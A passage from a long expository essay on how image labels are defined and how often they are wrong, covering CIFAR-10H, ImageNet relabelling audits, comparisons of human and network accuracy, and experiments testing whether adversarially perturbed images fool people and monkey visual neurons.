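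The proportions show how a crowd divides, not how unsure any one person is. If 40 people out of 50 click "cat" and ten click "dog", all 50 may have been confident or all may have been guessing. Participants also had no button for "cannot tell", so a picture that nobody could recognise would show up in the data as scattered answers.

Peterson and colleagues then trained networks on the proportions. In ordinary training the target for a picture is 100 per cent "cat", but here it could be 80 per cent "cat" and 20 per cent "dog". The loss for a picture x is

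$$-\sum_{k} p_{\text{people}}(k \mid x)\,\log p_{\theta}(k \mid x)$$

where k runs over the ten classes, the first term is the share of people who chose class k, and the second is the probability that the network gives it. The loss is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the human shares. A network that is certain of "cat" on a picture that divides people pays a penalty, even though "cat" is the official label.

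They tried this with eight network designs, training on only 9,000 pictures at a time because the human judgements cover only the test set. They then tested the networks on the 50,000 pictures of the regular CIFAR-10 training set, where average accuracy on the official labels rose from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent. On a set of less familiar pictures, in which a zebra counted as a horse, for instance, it rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent. The gains were modest but appeared for every design. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

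To test whether any softening of the labels would have helped, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained in the ordinary way and trained them further on different kinds of label. They then measured how closely the networks' probabilities matched those of people. For a design called VGG, the average loss against the human shares (lower is closer) was 0.54 after further training on ordinary labels, 0.42 when every cat picture got the same average "cat" proportions, and 0.34 when each picture got its own. Recording how often people confuse cats with dogs in general therefore helped, but less than recording how often they confuse each particular cat with a dog.

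The evidence is weaker for the claim in the title, that human uncertainty makes classification more robust. Against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255, accuracy improved for five of the eight designs. The biggest gain was from 17 to 29 per cent, but one design got worse by three points. Against PGD, accuracy fell to 0 per cent with ordinary labels and 1 per cent with human ones. The loss rose more slowly with human labels, which Peterson and colleagues take to mean that an attacker has to work harder. Still, a network that gets 99 per cent of the attacked pictures wrong isn't robust in any useful sense. The paper's lasting contribution is its data set, which shows how far people agree about the clean version of every CIFAR-10 test picture.

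Since then, more projects have let labellers express doubt. *Are we done with ImageNet?*, for example, gave them a "maybe" answer. *VisAlign* goes further by using the share of workers who chose each answer as the standard for its uncertain pictures. A network that confidently names an animal in one of these pictures can be wrong even if a few people would have named the same one. Some robustness tests instead use only pictures on which people all agree.

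### Dermatologists who disagree

Disagreement matters more in medicine, where the label is supposed to be a fact but often comes from expert opinion. In 2023 Stutz and colleagues, mostly at Google, studied a classifier of skin conditions whose reference answers came from dermatologists looking at photographs. Each dermatologist gave a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions the patient might have. Evaluators normally merge these lists into a single label and grade the classifier against it.

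Suppose three out of five dermatologists think a photographed rash is eczema and two think it is psoriasis. If the majority vote counts as the true label, a classifier that answers "eczema" gets full marks. But if the split reflects the real odds, that answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The classifier's score therefore depends on how the dermatologists' opinions are combined.

Stutz and colleagues used a more careful version of this idea. They used the dermatologists' lists to estimate a range of plausible probabilities for each condition, then averaged the classifier's score over many samples from that range. They found that a large part of the data set had substantially uncertain labels and that the usual method had badly overestimated the classifier's performance. But this correction can't show which disease each patient had. If all the dermatologists make the same mistake,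 their lists will agree, and the label will look certain even though it is wrong. Only outside evidence, such as a biopsy, could reveal the error.

### Does a picture show anything apart from its viewers?

Everyone accepts that there is a fact about what the rash in the photograph is, but it is less obvious that there is one about whether a picture shows a cat.

Some concepts seem to be defined by their effect on us. A joke is funny if it tends to amuse people, and it makes little sense to say that a joke is hilarious although nobody could ever find it so. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for such concepts in 1989. Applied to pictures, the idea would be:

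*A picture shows a cat if and only if suitable viewers, in suitable conditions, would see a cat in it.*

There is a good case for defining an image's correct label by how people respond to it. A picture file contains only numbers, and it is hard to see what could make one arrangement of them a cat picture except that it looks like a cat to someone. The definition easily covers drawings and generated pictures. It also allows for mistakes, since a tired or hurried viewer can get the answer wrong. CIFAR-10's rule that the class name should be a likely answer to "What is in this picture?" is already very nearly a response-dependent definition.

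The problem is the word "suitable". Ordinary viewers can't tell an Australian terrier from a silky terrier, but breeders can. If we choose breeders because they identify breeds more accurately, then a right answer existed before we asked them, and their response doesn't create it. The philosopher Crispin Wright frames this kind of question using Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Applied to image labels, the question is whether careful viewers say "cat" because the picture shows a cat, or whether it shows a cat because careful viewers say so.

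The rival answer is that a photograph shows whatever was in front of the camera. A photograph of one identical twin shows her and not her sister, even if no viewer could tell. Richard Wollheim, a philosopher of art, argued that there is a right and a wrong way to see a picture, and that for a photograph this depends largely on how it was made. Someone who sees the wrong person in a portrait has made a mistake, however strong the resemblance. This answer explains why we ask the photographer when we can't make out a blurred shape, and how everyone could have been wrong about the wax apple. But it doesn't help much with a generated picture, or with the horse photograph after an attacker has replaced every pixel.

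Both answers are partly right, because "shows" has two meanings. It can refer to what was photographed, which the photograph's history settles, or to what is visible in the picture, which I see no way to settle without mentioning viewers. People who build a data set choose between these meanings when they write the labeling instructions, whether or not they notice. For CIFAR-10, they mostly chose what is visible. Anyone who relabels an altered CIFAR-10 picture therefore has to decide which viewers count and how long they may look, because people can label the same picture differently after a glance than after a minute's study.

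## The ceiling that imperfect labels set on accuracy

Wrong labels in a test keep even a perfect classifier from scoring 100 per cent. A network also learns wrong answers from wrong labels in its training data, but it can still learn to be right more often than the people who labelled its pictures. A test whose labels have the same flaws won't show this.

### Random errors

Suppose each test picture has one correct class out of K, and a share η of the labels are wrong. The classifier's true accuracy, a, is the share of pictures it classifies correctly. Its measured accuracy, m, is the share on which it matches the label. Assume for now that its mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes, and that both are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes.

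The classifier matches the label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − η). It also matches if both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)η, and happen to name the same wrong class, which has a chance of 1 in K − 1. Adding these gives

$$m = a(1-\eta) + \frac{(1-a)\,\eta}{K-1}$$

If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95 per cent. With the same labels and ten classes, a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time scores about 85.6 per cent. Only about 0.06 points of that score come from cases where the classifier and the label happen to give the same wrong class.

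Random label errors do only limited harm. In the ten-class example, each extra point of true accuracy raises the measured score by about 0.94 points, so the better classifier still scores higher. Anyone who knows η can also solve the equation for the true accuracy, a.

### Copied errors

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a network trained on labels that people produced in the same way as the test labels can learn the same mistakes. If a test of 1,000 pictures has 50 wrong labels, a perfect classifier matches the other 950 and scores 95 per cent. A second classifier that repeats the wrong label on 25 of those 50 pictures and is right about everything else has a true accuracy of 97.5 per cent. It also scores 97.5 per cent, because it matches the 950 correct labels and 25 of the wrong ones, so it ranks above the perfect classifier. A classifier that repeated all 50 mistakes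 would score 100 per cent.

More generally, let c be the share of mislabelled pictures on which a classifier repeats the wrong label, and r the share on which it gives the right answer. On correctly labelled pictures its score and its true accuracy are the same, so the whole difference comes from the mislabelled ones:

$$m - a = \eta\,(c - r)$$

A test overstates a classifier's accuracy when the classifier repeats more wrong labels than it corrects. The score alone doesn't reveal this, so someone has to find the mislabeled images and check the classifier's answers for them.

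### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten popular data sets. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 network to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 validation pictures as likely mislabelled. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged picture and chose the official label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. For 2,916 pictures, or 5.8 per cent of the validation set, fewer than three of the five chose the official label alone.

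That figure is a minimum, because the workers never saw the pictures that the network had not flagged. Experts therefore checked a sample of 1,934 flagged and unflagged pictures, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They judged 16 per cent of the unflagged labels wrong, which raises the estimated error rate for ImageNet to nearly 20 per cent. However, they counted a label as wrong if the picture also showed an object from another class. Counting those labels as correct lowers the estimate to roughly 9 per cent.

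*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough relabelling so far of the whole ImageNet validation set. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object they noticed on first viewing that belonged to one of the thousand classes. They worked through related classes together, rewrote unclear definitions and could consult suggestions from networks. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 per cent of pictures that show nothing from any ImageNet class, for which no answer could be right. A third of the pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier can name something that is plainly there and still be marked wrong.

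| Audit of ImageNet's validation labels | What the checkers did | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers | Checked 5,440 suspicious labels | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | Checked a sample of 1,934 pictures | About 20% |
| *Are we done with ImageNet?* | Accepted or rejected proposed labels | 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Boxed every object they noticed | About 12% |

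The third figure comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which compares the last two relabellings picture by picture. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 per cent of the pictures. Given their separate error rates, both reject the original label for only about 6 per cent. The accuracy ceiling on ImageNet therefore depends a good deal on who checks the labels.

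Wrong labels are much rarer on CIFAR-10. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 54 among the 10,000 test pictures. Guo counts a label as wrong if most people in CIFAR-10H chose another class, and finds that 0.8 per cent are wrong. Errors this rare can't account for the quarter of attacked pictures that the best robust network gets wrong, although an attack can also change a picture so that its correct label no longer fits.

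The best ordinary network in Bunzel's survey is already at this ceiling. It scores 99.5 per cent, so it matches about 9,950 labels, but by Guo's count only about 9,920 labels are right. On at least 30 or so pictures, then, its answer must match a label that most people disagree with. The network may be reproducing labelling errors, or it may be classifying those pictures correctly. Krizhevsky's labellers knew which search term had found each picture, so on a tiny, blurred image the label may be right and most people wrong.

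### Do networks repeat the wrong labels?

Northcutt and colleagues tested directly whether networks copy labelling errors. They compared 34 networks on the 1,428 mislabelled ImageNet pictures for which a majority of the workers had agreed on a replacement label. The ranking nearly reversed when the networks were scored on the corrected labels instead of the original ones. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. The larger networks had apparently learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, better than the smaller ones had.

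These 1,428 pictures are only 2.9 per cent of the set used for this comparison, and correcting them hardly changed the ranking on the full test. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 only if such pictures made up about 9 per cent. The reversal is also less impressive than it looks, because they used ResNet-50 to flag each picture and suggest its new label. The corrected labels were therefore bound to favour ResNet-50 and probably its close relatives, and the top two networks on those labels were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

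Pictures with several objects provide evidence that doesn't depend on one network's suggestions. More than three quarters of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, and many show a keyboard and a desk. *Are we done with ImageNet?* calculates how often a classifier would match the official label if it picked at random from the correct objects. For the class "desktop computer", it would match 29.9 per cent of the time, but two strong networks matched 71.1 per cent of the time. They had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet's labellers tended to record. Tsipras and colleagues found that networks could predict the recorded label even on pictures where most people would choose a different main object.

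The figures Volkov and colleagues published give a rough minimum for how often EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested, repeated wrong labels. It matched the original label on 91.3 per cent of the 48,114 pictures that show at least one ImageNet class. Correct answers on correctly labelled pictures make up at most 88.5 points of that. The rest, at least about 1,370 pictures, must be wrong labels that it repeated, which is a third of all the wrong labels in the group. If its errors were independent of the labellers' and spread over a thousand classes, it would have repeated almost none of the wrong labels.

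EVA-02 gave a correct answer on about another third of the mislabelled pictures, so c and r are both substantial. On the whole corrected set it scored 91.4 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that reads text and images. But on mislabelled pictures with a single correct class, EVA-02 was right 35.6 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 46.1 per cent. This reversal would be expected if EVA-02 had learned some of the mistakes in ImageNet's labels during training. However, the annotators could see suggestions from networks, and in a later round of checking these came from general-purpose models, which may have biased the new labels in favour of such models.

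Networks also disagree with many wrong labels. Guo tested 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels and found 1,892 pictures on which all of them disagreed with the official label. By the new annotations, 61 per cent of these labels were wrong, compared with 11.1 per cent overall. Only 11 per cent of the pictures had a correct label and a single labelled object, as someone building a hard test would want.

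### People and networks on the same photographs

Claims that networks had beaten people at ImageNet go back to about 2015 and relied on just two people, tested by Russakovsky and colleagues. Each person could give five answers per picture, and a picture counted as an error only if none of the five matched its label. One person labelled 1,500 pictures with an error rate of 5.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. The other labelled 258 pictures with an error rate of 12.0 per cent, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8. Whether the network had reached human level therefore depended on which person it was compared with. Both had also had little practice for a test with a thousand classes, the first on 500 pictures and the second on 100.

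*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared people and networks more fairly. Three of the researchers spent three months reviewing every different label that 72 networks had given to about 40,000 pictures, and marked each as correct or incorrect. A picture could then have several correct labels, and any of them counted as a right answer. Five members of the team trained for the test, with extra practice on terriers, monkeys and other difficult groups. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog show judge.

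Each of the five then labelled 2,000 pictures over 28 days and could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per class. Half the pictures came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers collected using the original procedure. The typical picture took 26 seconds to label, but some took as long as 40 minutes.

On the ImageNet pictures, the five people scored between 91.9 and 97.3 per cent, and the best network scored 95.5. Three of the five people beat it. All five beat it on ImageNetV2, because its accuracy fell by 5.9 points while no person's accuracy changed by more than one point. People did worst on dogs. All five got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Of the 27 pictures that every network got wrong, 19 showed objects.

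Three of the five people had helped decide which answers were correct, which might have given them an advantage. To reduce that advantage, they stayed away from the data for six months before training. The other two had never seen the pictures, and they also beat the best network.

Two years later, the networks were ahead. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes that a large network had made on 20,000 of these pictures. A panel of five examined each one, discussed disagreements, searched the web for evidence and concluded that 44 per cent were not mistakes. In one case, the network had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious sign that it was one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found photographs of the city's taxis and concluded that the network was right.

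The panel then reviewed the mistakes of a second network, Greedy Soups, and compared it with the best person from the earlier study on the same 1,000 pictures.

| | All classes | Objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network, 2020 labels | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Best person, 2020 labels | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Greedy Soups, 2022 labels | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Same person, 2022 labels | 97.4% | 99.0% |

The network's lead over all classes is about 12 pictures in 1,000, and the person was still very slightly ahead on objects. The review also favoured the networks. The panel looked only at pictures that a network had apparently got wrong, so its corrections could raise the network's score but hardly lower it. If a network repeated a wrong label, nobody reviewed the picture. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that the review missed these errors, which are exactly the ones that c counts.

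The average also includes some strange mistakes. The panel judged that about 40 per cent of the first network's remaining errors would be obvious to anyone who understood the classes, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Even so, the best networks now match or beat a well-trained person on clean photographs, at least over the thousand classes as a whole. Most of their advantage is in telling similar animals apart, where the labels come closest to recording facts that ordinary viewers can't see.

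### How a network can outdo its labellers

A network fits one set of weights to many labels, so labelling mistakes on similar pictures can cancel out. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 very similar pictures of cats, of which 800 are labelled "cat" and the other 200 have labels scattered over nine other classes. If nothing in the pictures distinguishes the wrong labels from the right ones, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 80 per cent for every picture. Its top answer is then "cat" for all 1,000 pictures, which is correct every time, even though only 80 per cent of the labels were correct.

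The pattern of labelling errors matters more than their number. If 60 per cent of cat pictures were labelled wrongly, but the errors were spread evenly over nine other classes, "cat" would still be the most common label at 40 per cent, and each of the others would have less than 7 per cent. With enough pictures, the network could still learn the right answer. But if all the wrong labels were "dog", the network would learn to answer "dog" because that would be the most common label.

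The cancelling also fails if the network memorises individual labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels scored 82.5 per cent on the new labels after 90 passes through the data and 82.9 after 270, but only 81.6 after 900. The team then used a stronger network to remove the roughly 10 per cent of training pictures whose labels did not match its predictions. A ResNet-50 trained on the remaining pictures scored 83.7 per cent after 270 passes and 83.3 after 900.

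With several labels per picture, errors can cancel out before training starts. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. But a majority vote can be less accurate than its best labeller. If one person is right 95 per cent of the time and two others are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 88.9 per cent of the time.

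Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to find the good labellers without an answer key. Their method starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It compares each person's answers with the guess to estimate how often that person mistakes one class for another. It then uses these error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In a yes-or-no task, a person who is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct, ends up with a vote of weight

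$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives the 95 per cent labeller a weight of 2.9 and the other two 0.85 each, so together they can't outvote the more accurate labeller. *Are we done with ImageNet?* used this method to combine its raters' answers. Simple majority voting did worse. About 91 per cent of the labels it kept were correct, but it missed 28 per cent of the labels that experts had accepted.

A classifier can agree with a labeller more often than two labellers agree with each other. If two people are each right 90 per cent of the time on a ten-class task, with independent and evenly spread errors, they agree on about 81 per cent of the pictures. A perfect classifier would agree with each of them on 90 per cent. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this in a wide range of simulations. Their simulated classifiers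 exceeded the agreement between labellers even when the labellers were noisy and applied somewhat different rules, provided the classifier could represent the task reasonably well.

Some networks trained on ImageNet predict new human judgements slightly better than the original labels do, even though the networks learned from training labels collected in the same way as the originals. The original labels match the new raters' labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?* for 90.0 per cent of the pictures. A network called Noisy Student matches them for 90.6 per cent, and a combination of three networks for 91.2 per cent. Averaging out label errors can't fully explain this, because the best networks had also learned from many pictures outside ImageNet.

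Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the effect of imperfect labels by using a weak network in place of human labellers. AlexNet, an old design, labelled ImageNet pictures with 56.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers used its labels to train the final layer of two stronger networks, which had already learned from unlabelled pictures. These networks reached 60.7 and 64.2 per cent accuracy, both higher than AlexNet's. With correct labels, they would have reached 63.7 and 74.9 per cent.

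Later theory helps explain the gain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simplified setting that the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with the teacher's labels. The proof assumes the student already knows enough to express the right answers.

### When labellers share an error

All these methods depend on errors that differ from one labeller or picture to another. If most labellers make the same mistake, the majority vote is wrong. The method of Dawid and Skene can then increase the error, because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability and may give the lowest weight to the one person who is right. Volkov and colleagues make the same objection to crowdsourced labels in general, that voting reduces random errors but not the biases annotators share. Most of the errors that Northcutt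 and colleagues confirmed were systematic in this way.

Burns and colleagues worry that human errors may be harder for a network to avoid learning than AlexNet's errors. A capable network that has learned a great deal about people may easily predict a labeller's answers, including the mistakes. It could then get a lower training loss by imitating the labeller than by answering correctly.

As with the dermatologists' diagnoses, exposing a shared error takes outside evidence. One ImageNet picture was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from a sidewinder. Annotators working with Volkov and colleagues corrected the label and confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A network trained differently can also help. In an earlier project by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the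 annotators reconsidered difficult pictures on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. About half the time, they accepted its answer or added it to their own. They kept their labels in the other half, so GPT-4o's disagreement was a good reason to recheck a label but not enough to replace it.

Whether a network's answer is an error can depend on the kind of label. Vasudevan and colleagues found a picture labeled "bee" that shows a bee-fly, a fly that resembles a bee. The network had answered "fly". If careful viewers all see a bee, the network was wrong by the perception-based label but right by the fact-based one. A network can learn the fact-based label only if its training includes information, beyond those viewers' answers, that distinguishes the two insects.

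## How easily people are fooled by altered images

The people who competed with networks on ImageNet saw only unaltered photographs. Other experimenters have tried transfer attacks on people by showing them photographs altered to fool networks. Early attempts had small effects, but a 2023 experiment had a very large one.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues did three things to improve their chances of finding an effect on people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, since an attack that works on many networks is more likely to work on another system. They gave each network a layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't depend on detail people can't see. They also showed the pictures so briefly that people made some mistakes even on unaltered ones, which made a small effect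 easier to detect.

The 38 participants sorted pictures as cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, or broccoli or cabbages, depending on the session. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns to cut short any further processing. Participants answered by pressing one of two buttons. The perturbation budget was 32/255.

Some pictures had their perturbation turned upside down. This kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture, and it changed two test networks' answers less than 1.5 per cent of the time. The upside-down version also misled people less than the original did, so the attack did more than make pictures dirtier. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with a difference in error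 rates of between 4 and 9 percentage points.

In another test, participants chose between two classes when the image belonged to neither. For example, someone sorting cats and dogs might see an airplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", with a budget of 40/255. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the attack favoured more than half the time. Lower picture quality can't explain this, because it would give people no reason to prefer one wrong answer to the other.

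Some of the effect remained without a time limit. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people take as long as they liked over the pictures of cats and dogs, the error rate was 13.5 per cent with the attack and 8.9 per cent with the control. The researchers accept that the perturbation may just have hidden parts of the picture that people needed.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a fooled network would label a picture. They told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess the labels, with no time limit. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that other researchers had evolved until a network confidently classified them as, say, a bagel or a baseball. Most were not photographs with a small perturbation.

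Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments, most with 200 people each, and reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. In one experiment, people had 48 labels to choose from for each of 48 patterns, and 88 per cent of participants beat chance. People did about as well when the researchers dropped the story about the machine and just asked, "What is this?"

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. With 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the machine once in 48 tries on average, so the method counted anyone who matched it at least twice as agreeing with it, along with half of those who matched it once. By this method, 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. The researchers recalculated the results as the average share of pictures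 on which people chose the machine's label.

| What people had to do | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the machine's label for a pattern and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Choose between the machine's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from a list of 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Label the pattern themselves from the same list | 90% | 10% | 2% |
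| Match a label to one of eight pictures that look like television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Guess which wrong digit the machine saw | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Guess the label of a photograph with a small altered patch | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Guess the label of a 3D object with an altered surface | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but each of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on fewer than half the patterns. A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement, including one that looks like a chainlink fence and that the network labeled "chainlink fence".

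The choice of wrong answers also mattered. A network labelled a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. People can guess that label if the alternatives are random, but Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain a glowing orange shape. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8 per cent with random alternatives to 28.5 per cent with four options chosen in this way, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They also made new static-like pictures that networks labelled with high confidence, and people matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance.

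The reply is convincing about the size of the effect. Some agreement between people and networks remains, probably because both associate certain colours and shapes with a class. But neither side showed that people are easy to fool. A person can see why a machine would call an orange pattern a bagel without believing that it is one. Zhou and Firestone make this distinction themselves, comparing the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't look as if it *is* a dog. The networks couldn't express this difference because they had to choose a label.

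### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether people respond at all to perturbations of the size researchers normally use against networks. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like something else. Asking them to name the object would have revealed little, because the original object is so obvious. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

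In the most careful version, an attack had pushed one copy of the photograph towards one class and the other copy towards another. Participants might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which was more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, which was more like a truck. They tended to choose the copy that had been pushed towards the class in the question. A preference for the cleaner or the more distorted picture would not explain this, because it would not change with the question. About 390 people took part, and the bias was roughly 5 to 7 percentage points across all four budgets.

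Even at a budget of 2/255, people chose the picture the attack favoured 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A network not used to design the attack chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. The effect on people is statistically reliable because so many took part, but it would be hard to notice in any one person.

The experiment shows that people are slightly sensitive to the patterns that fool networks, which is some evidence that these patterns are not pure noise to us. But the people in it were not fooled in the ordinary sense. Others who had to classify a single altered picture made relatively few errors, even at 16/255.

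### Attacks designed on robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that people can be fooled. The researchers designed their image changes using robust networks as well as ordinary ones. Robust networks can still be fooled, but the changes that fool them often look meaningful to people. If such a network were roughly as stable as a person, people might share its remaining weaknesses.

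Gaziv and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, 224 by 224 pixels, of dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They altered each photograph with PGD within an l2 budget, and concentrated on budgets up to 30. They chose 30 because people still recognise the object after random changes of that size. That limit is also less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

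The 119 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds. A blank grey screen followed for another 200 milliseconds, and then nine buttons appeared, one for each kind of animal. Participants had unlimited time to answer. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which the team used to estimate how often each person clicked at random and to correct the results for it.

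When perturbations at the full l2 budget of 30 came from a robust network trained at a budget of 3, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Networks adversarially trained at budgets of 1 and 10 produced attacks that worked less well on people than those from the network trained at 3.

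The 90 per cent figure is less informative than it sounds, because people had nine buttons and none for "cannot tell". If the attack had only made the pictures unrecognisable and everyone had guessed at random, about 89 per cent of the answers would still have differed from the original category.

A second experiment deals with this problem by aiming the attack at a particular animal, such as turning a dog into a crab. People chose the target animal about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing. Ruined pictures could not produce that result. A simple blend could not produce it either, because when the team mixed in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on changes to the image, people did not see the target any more often than before.

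The method also worked on images outside the original set of photographs. It succeeded 55 per cent of the time on assorted photographs from the internet and social media, and 70 per cent when it started from random noise, though for some animals the results from noise looked unconvincing. Short viewing times don't seem to explain the effect. In a follow-up, people left the original animal out of their answers about as often whether they saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds.

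Whether these people made mistakes depends on the kind of label, as with the CIFAR-10 horse that people see as a dog. By a perception-based label, they were right if viewers with plenty of time would also see a crab. The experiment stopped at 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't show what people would see after a minute.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a network by trying the same perturbations on a second copy of the robust network, which they had trained from a different random start. The perturbations had to be about twice as large for people's answers to change as often as this network's did. By this measure, people were harder to fool, though not by a huge margin.

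### Recordings from monkey visual cortex

Experiments on monkeys allow a closer comparison, because researchers can record from the brain while the animal looks at a picture. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects. Each site's response r is the number of electrical spikes it produced shortly after a picture appeared. They defined the sensitivity of site i as

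$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

This is the largest change in response that an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over pictures. Dividing it by σ, the normal spread of the site's responses to unaltered pictures, lets us compare a neuron with a unit in a network.

The team couldn't compute the maximum directly, so they built a network model of the 21 sites and attacked the model. The monkey saw each resulting picture for 100 milliseconds, and the team used the recordings to improve the model before designing the next day's attacks. At a budget of 1, which is less than the change from turning one black pixel white, the attacks on the sixth and last day changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much as those on the second day.

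Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, while units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The true gap between the robust networks and the neurons may be larger, because the team had full access to the networks' gradients but could attack the neurons only through an imperfect model.

Some sites normally respond strongly to one category and weakly to another, and the attacks could also override this preference. With an average budget of about 4, an altered picture from a site's least preferred category could excite it as much as its most preferred category did. At a budget of 10, such pictures produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the most preferred category.

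*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended this to groups of neurons in three monkeys. The researchers tried to raise the activity of one chosen site without changing that of its neighbours. In one example, a site that produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for unaltered pictures averaged 514 for the altered ones, while the responses of nearby sites barely changed. The researchers could also push a group of sites towards a chosen pattern of activity, though less strongly than their model predicted.

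Neither team asked the monkeys what was in the picture, so the recordings do not show that the animals saw something else. The researchers could barely see the changes to the images, and they suggest that many different states of this brain area may go with the same visual experience. A later stage of the brain could ignore a large change in response at a single site. The recordings do show that the part of the brain that recognises objects is not especially stable under small changes to an image. If people are hard to fool with such changes, it is probably because of how the brain combines the responses of many neurons.

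### An unequal test

When a transfer attack fails on a person, the person may be robust, or the network used to design the attack may have been a poor guide to what fools people. Every figure for human robustness could therefore be too high.

Testing a classifier with an attack designed on a different network can greatly underestimate how easily it is fooled. The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues looked nearly immune to an attack designed on an ordinary network, but a white-box attack, designed on the robust network itself, fooled it on more than half the pictures. Until 2023, most experimenters also used ordinary networks to design their attacks on people. When Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks instead, people looked less immune. In the monkey experiment, the neurons also seemed more sensitive each time the model of them improved.

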